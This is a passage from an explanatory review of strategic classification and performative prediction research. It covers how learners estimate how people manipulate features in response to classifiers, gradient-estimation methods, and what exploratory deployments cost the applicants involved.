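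### How much does a wrong cost matter in practice?

The appendix also tests what happens when a learner guesses the costs instead of measuring them. Björkegren and colleagues asked 13 experts and 158 online workers how much a typical Kenyan smartphone owner would change each behaviour if paid to. The guesses were poor. Across seven behaviours used in the rules, the costs implied by the survey varied by a factor of at most 1.5, while the measured costs varied by a factor of about 100.

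They then built rules on both sets of costs and used their fitted model of behaviour to predict the error, in dollars:

| Rule | Income, formula hidden | Income, formula shown | Intelligence, formula hidden | Intelligence, formula shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores manipulation | 3.572 | 3.876 | 4.972 | 4.988 |
| Uses costs from the survey | 3.577 | 3.644 | 4.982 | 4.989 |
| Uses measured costs | 3.584 | 3.591 | 4.973 | 4.975 |

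For income, the rule based on guesses achieved about 80% of the improvement available from measured costs. For intelligence it achieved none, although little improvement was available. These results are predictions, and the researchers did not deploy the survey-based rules.

A simulation in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* gives a more extreme case. The squared loss after manipulation was 3,961 for an ordinary regression and 1.9 for a rule trained with the true costs. A rule trained with costs twice the true ones, and with no interactions between features, had a loss of 10.8. The researchers chose the parameters to show how badly standard methods can fail, which makes any allowance for manipulation look good. Still, both results are far from Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's worst case, in which a rule trained with the wrong cost can do as badly as guessing.

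### The price of caution

Preparing for manipulation lowers accuracy when it doesn't happen. In the income example, if people don't see the formula, the rule with measured costs has a predicted error only 0.3% higher than the standard rule's. The difference is much larger in the simulation, where the rule trained on the true costs has a loss of 9.2 without manipulation, compared with 0.27 for ordinary regression. A rule trained for a strong response puts little weight on the features that predict best, and it is accurate only if people respond that way.

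Preparing for too much manipulation reduces accuracy in a similar way. Suppose the bank's best guess for the reach in the two normal groups is 1, but it sets its threshold at 1.5 to be safe. If the guess was right, its accuracy is 81.2% instead of 84.1%. If the true reach is 2, the stricter threshold gives 81.2% instead of 73.9%. If these are the only two possibilities, the stricter threshold has higher expected accuracy when the chance of a reach of 2 is above about 28%.

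Accuracy does not show who is harmed by a more cautious threshold. If the reach is 1, raising the threshold from 1 to 1.5 reduces the share of defaulters who get a loan from 16% to 7%, but the share of repayers who are rejected rises from 16% to 31%. Geary and colleagues point out that a classifier built to resist gaming can force people who had no wish to game it to do so, to their own detriment, and write that nobody has yet found an adequate solution.

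## Can the missing gradient be learned by deploying classifiers?

A bank that gets only one attempt has to guess how far applicants will move, but if it can deploy several classifiers, it can estimate the indirect derivative from how applicants respond to them. The number of people it has to try classifiers on depends mainly on how much it assumes about their responses.

### Comparing losses without a response model

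*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner that publishes a linear classifier in each round and observes one agent's response. The learner sees the agent's changed features and true label, but not the original features or the agent's cost of changing them, which can differ between agents.

Methods that use only the value of a loss, and not its derivatives, are called zeroth-order methods. Here, the learner picks a random direction S of length 1, shifts its d weights from w to w + δS, and observes the loss L on the next agent. Its estimate of the gradient is

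(d/δ) · L(w + δS) · S

On average, this estimate equals the gradient of a slightly smoothed loss. It includes the indirect derivative because the agent has responded to the shifted classifier.

In the worked example with weight θ, the average loss after responses is 0.25θ² − θ. At θ = 1 with δ = 0.1, the learner tries either 1.1 or 0.9. Trying 1.1 gives a loss of −0.7975 and an estimate of −7.975, and trying 0.9 gives a loss of −0.6975 and an estimate of +6.975. The average of the two estimates is −0.5, the true total derivative. But each estimate is far from −0.5, so the learner needs about 5,600 trials to get a standard error of 0.1, even if every trial measures the average loss exactly.

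More parameters make this worse. Each loss gives information about the slope in only one direction, and in many dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. The factor d corrects for this on average, but it also magnifies the noise. Each estimate's length is d/δ times the loss, so the number of trials needed for a given accuracy grows as d². Estimating the gradient for ten parameters takes about 100 times as many trials as for one.

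The learner also has to use different people for each classifier. In the population with two normal groups, the bank could estimate the slope of its error at a threshold of 0 by trying thresholds of −0.1 and 0.1, but it would need about 20,000 people to get a standard error of 0.03. With a correct response model, it needed only 1,000, because it could test both thresholds on the same people.

Even with an accurate gradient, training can stop at a bad local minimum if the loss has one. Dong and colleagues prove that the loss after agents respond is convex, and so has no bad local minima, if the cost of a move is positive and convex and doubling the move multiplies the cost by 2ʳ for some r above 1. Squared distance meets these conditions. Agents in this model gain from every unit of score, so if a move costs ‖x′ − x‖²/(2e), they move by ew. Their score is then w·x + e‖w‖², which is convex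 in w.

The proof also assumes that only people with negative labels respond. Dong and colleagues justify this with the example of spam, where legitimate senders should not have to rewrite their emails. But the assumption removes the difficult part of the problem, since the loss on an applicant who would repay and who responds need not be convex. The theorem doesn't cover a bank whose creditworthy applicants also adjust their features, or applicants who only want to pass a threshold.

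Under these conditions, the learner's average loss approaches what the best fixed classifier would have achieved, given how agents would have responded to it. After n rounds, the gap is proportional to √d/n^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. The learner can close the gap faster by using the ordinary gradient for agents who don't respond to the classifier.

Miller and colleagues show that when everyone responds, the average loss after responses is convex under two conditions. First, if the loss has strong convexity γ and smoothness β, the sensitivity ε of the data must be at most γ/(2β), which is half the limit below which retraining is sure to converge. Second, any fixed classifier's loss on the data caused by a mixture of two parameter settings must be no higher than the average of its losses on the data caused by each. The second condition holds if the loss is convex in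 the features and responses shift the features linearly, as in the worked example. There, the theorem gives a curvature of 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, which is the exact value. For some losses, such as squared error when predictions shift only the outcome, the average loss is convex no matter how strong the response is.

### Estimating how the distribution moves

A learner can save trials by using what it already knows. It knows its own loss function and may know the general shape of the data, but it doesn't know how the data shift when the classifier changes.

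Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, call their method performative gradient descent. They assume that the data have a density p(z; f(θ)), where the form of p is known but the function f is not. For example, p might be a normal distribution and f(θ) its mean. The average loss after responses is

R(θ) = ∫ L(θ, z) p(z; f(θ)) dz

The parameter θ appears in both the loss and the density, so the derivative has two terms:

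dR/dθ = ∫ (∂L/∂θ) p dz + [∫ L (∂p/∂f) dz] · df/dθ

The first is the average direct derivative. In the second, ∂p/∂f equals p · ∂ln p/∂f, which turns the integral into an average over people the learner can observe:

indirect derivative = E[L(θ, z) · ∂ln p(z; f)/∂f] · df/dθ

This is the score-function formula from before, split into a part the learner can calculate and the slope df/dθ. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the average becomes E[L · (z − μ)]/σ². It measures whether people with higher features have higher or lower losses, and so how the average loss changes if everybody's features rise.

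In the worked example, this average is −θ and dμ/dθ is 0.25, so the indirect derivative is −0.25θ, as found earlier. The learner can get the slope dμ/dθ from ordinary retraining. Deploying a weight of 1 gives a mean feature of 1.25, and deploying a weight of 1.25 gives 1.3125, so the slope is 0.0625/0.25 = 0.25.

Sampling noise makes this less accurate. If features have a standard deviation of 1 and the learner sees 1,000 people under each classifier, the standard error of the slope is 0.18, almost as large as the slope. Spacing the classifiers further apart reduces the noise but adds error if the mean doesn't change linearly. If the classifier has d parameters, the learner also needs at least d past changes to it that together span all d dimensions.

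Izzo and colleagues prove that their method converges for a single parameter and a one-dimensional normal distribution with fixed variance. In a simulated spam filter with one feature, the method reduced the loss by about 9% compared with gradient steps that ignore the response. In a simulated regression where the stable point was far from the optimal one, it reduced the loss by more than a factor of ten. The simulated data were normally distributed, as the method assumes.

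This approach does not fit people who stop exactly at a decision boundary, because their features have no density there. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) addresses a different problem, which arises when people respond gradually. Suppose agents in the worked example cover half of the remaining distance to their new response each week. A learner that raises the weight from 1 to 2 and measures after one week gets a slope of 0.125, half the true value, and would settle on a weight of 1.6 instead of 2. Measuring after three weeks would give a slope of 0.219. The paper's method reduces this error by modelling the data as depending on the population's earlier state as well as the current classifier.

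### Exploring first, then optimising

The learner can also explore first and train afterwards. Miller and colleagues assume that responses shift the data linearly, so that z = z₀ + Mθ, where z₀ is the data a person would present without responding to the classifier and M is an unknown matrix. In the first stage, the learner deploys n randomly chosen classifiers, observes one person under each, and estimates M by least squares. It then observes n more people under a classifier with all weights at zero, which gives nobody a reason to change their data. In the second stage, it uses z₀ + Mθ to simulate how these people would respond to any θ, and minimises the average loss without deploying another classifier.

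This two-stage method needs a number of people proportional to d/Δ to get within Δ of the lowest possible loss, where d is the number of parameters, while zeroth-order methods need d²/Δ². With ten parameters and Δ = 0.01, and ignoring constants, that is 1,000 people instead of a million. On the credit-scoring simulator, when applicants responded weakly, the two-stage method converged after a few thousand samples, while the zeroth-order method had not fully converged after a million. However, the simulated applicants shifted their features linearly, exactly as the two-stage method assumes.

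### When is a wrong model better than none?

*Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2024) studies what happens when the response model is wrong. The learner deploys a varied set of classifiers, fits a response model to the data, and then finds the classifier that would be best if the model were true. The model can be any family with adjustable parameters, including agents who maximise gain minus cost. With such agents, the last step is the training problem from the earlier sections, using estimated costs instead of assumed ones.

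Two errors limit the result. The misspecification error is the largest gap, over all classifiers, between the true loss and the loss that the best-fitting model predicts. It remains however much data the learner collects. The statistical error is the further gap that comes from fitting the model to a limited sample. Lin and Zrnic prove that

extra loss ≤ 2 · (misspecification error + statistical error)

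The factor of 2 arises because the model can underestimate the chosen classifier's error rate and overestimate the best classifier's. If 5% of people behave arbitrarily and the model is right about everyone else, its predicted error rates are off by at most 5 percentage points, so misspecification adds at most 10 points to the learner's error rate.

For a broad class of models, the statistical error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of people, so halving the error takes four times as many people. The error of a method that assumes neither a model nor convexity can shrink as n^(−1/(d+1)), where d is the number of parameters. With ten parameters, halving that error takes 2,048 times as many people.

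A wrong model can do little harm, as the population with two normal groups shows. Suppose half the applicants have a reach of 0.5 and half have 1.5, but the bank believes that everyone has the same reach. The bank knows how features were distributed before it published a rule. It publishes a threshold of 0, finds 23% of applicants exactly at the threshold, and infers a reach of 0.97. With 1,000 applicants, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.06.

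| How the bank chooses | Threshold | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores responses | 0 | 73.2% |
| Fits one reach for everyone | 0.97 | 81.2% |
| Knows both reaches | 1 | 81.2% |

Lin and Zrnic suggest estimating the reach by counting people at the boundary. This relies on people finding the boundary exactly, but real credit scores don't suggest that they do. If applicants misjudge the threshold and end up scattered around it, the bank counts too few of them and infers too small a reach.

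Lin and Zrnic tested their method with deliberately wrong models. In one experiment, simulated agents with five features had a cost function that grew with distance to the power 2, 2.5 or 3, while the learner always assumed 2. The extra loss quickly approached zero when the true power was 2, but the learner settled on a slightly suboptimal classifier when it was 2.5 or 3. In all three cases, the zeroth-order method improved slowly and retraining stopped at a suboptimal classifier. Results on real credit data with simulated responses were similar, although the accuracy gap over retraining was smaller. The fitted model therefore does better when data are limited, but a method without a model could eventually overtake it.

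### What newer methods relax

Izzo and colleagues' method learns from the classifiers it happens to deploy, so it can get stuck. Suppose the learner in the worked example starts at the stable point, 4/3. The first steps use only the direct derivative, which is zero there, so the weight doesn't change. Unless the weight changes, the learner can't measure how people respond.

*Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by exploring at every step. The learner raises and lowers each parameter slightly, one at a time, and observes people under each version to estimate df/dθ, then uses the same score-function formula. The convergence proof holds for many parameters, and for the normal distribution as well as others such as the Poisson and log-normal. The learner still has to know which family of distributions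 the data come from.

They compared methods on four synthetic problems. When the mean moved linearly, fitting a model in advance was fastest. When the direct derivative was zero at the start, performative gradient descent stayed at its starting point. Fitting a model in advance improved the loss at first, then stalled because the model was wrong. The new method and a zeroth-order method both came close to the best loss. The new method also did well on pricing and logistic regression.

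The method is general, but each step needs 2d + 1 classifiers, where d is the number of parameters. That is 23 for a linear rule with ten features and a bias, and would be about 36,000 for the neural network with about 18,000 parameters. Hamaguchi and colleagues also tested a version that updates one parameter's slope at a time, which needs fewer classifiers per step but has no convergence proof. The bound on the number of samples for the full method grows as d^2.5, the same as for the zeroth-order method they compare it with, so the proof doesn't show that knowing the family reduces the data needed.

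*Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (Zhong, Liu and Liu, 2025) relaxes a different assumption by retraining a support vector machine with kernels, which allow curved boundaries. It measures the strength of the response by how much prediction errors change between deployments. Retraining converges if this strength multiplied by C is below 1, where C is the weight the learner puts on errors relative to a wide margin. The learner can therefore make retraining converge by lowering C, but the classifier may then fit the data less closely. The resulting classifier is stable but not necessarily optimal, because the method never estimates the indirect derivative.

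### What exploration costs the people involved

Researchers usually measure exploration by the number of samples or deployments it requires. Dong and colleagues also count the learner's losses during exploration, but not what agents spend to satisfy a classifier that lasts one round.

A trial threshold can decide whether an applicant gets a loan. In the population with two normal groups and a reach of 1, the best threshold rejects 16% of repayers. A bank that tries a threshold of 2 rejects 50% of them. If it tries a threshold of 0 instead, it lends to 50% of defaulters, up from 16%, and some of them may be worse off for having borrowed. An applicant who spends money to meet a trial threshold wastes that money if the bank withdraws the threshold before they apply.

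The random classifiers in Miller and colleagues' first stage would be harder to defend. Their weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero, so about half of the classifiers would reward missed payments. The method also works with small random changes to a sensible classifier, which would let a bank treat each person less badly. But the noise in the estimate grows as the changes shrink, so changes a tenth of the size need about 100 times as many people for the same precision.

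Björkegren and colleagues explored in a gentler way with the Kenyan phone app, because no loan depended on how people responded to the payments. This approach works when the learner can offer the incentive separately from the decision, and when people respond to a small payment much as they would to a loan.

Exploration can also leave some people worse off after it ends. Lin and Zrnic warn that a coarse model may misrepresent certain demographic groups. With the fitted threshold of 0.97, the bank accepts 94% of repayers with a reach of 1.5 but only 70% of those with a reach of 0.5. Any single threshold near the best one produces such a gap, but a bank that has fitted one reach for everybody cannot detect it from its model.

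Miller and colleagues point out that a learner can add to its objective a penalty for harmful effects on the data, such as a high average default rate. If the penalty is convex in the data and doesn't depend directly on the classifier, it preserves their convexity guarantees. Such a penalty has no effect on retraining, because its direct derivative with respect to the classifier is zero. A learner that has estimated how people respond can account for the penalty when choosing its final classifier, but not during the trials that produced the estimate.
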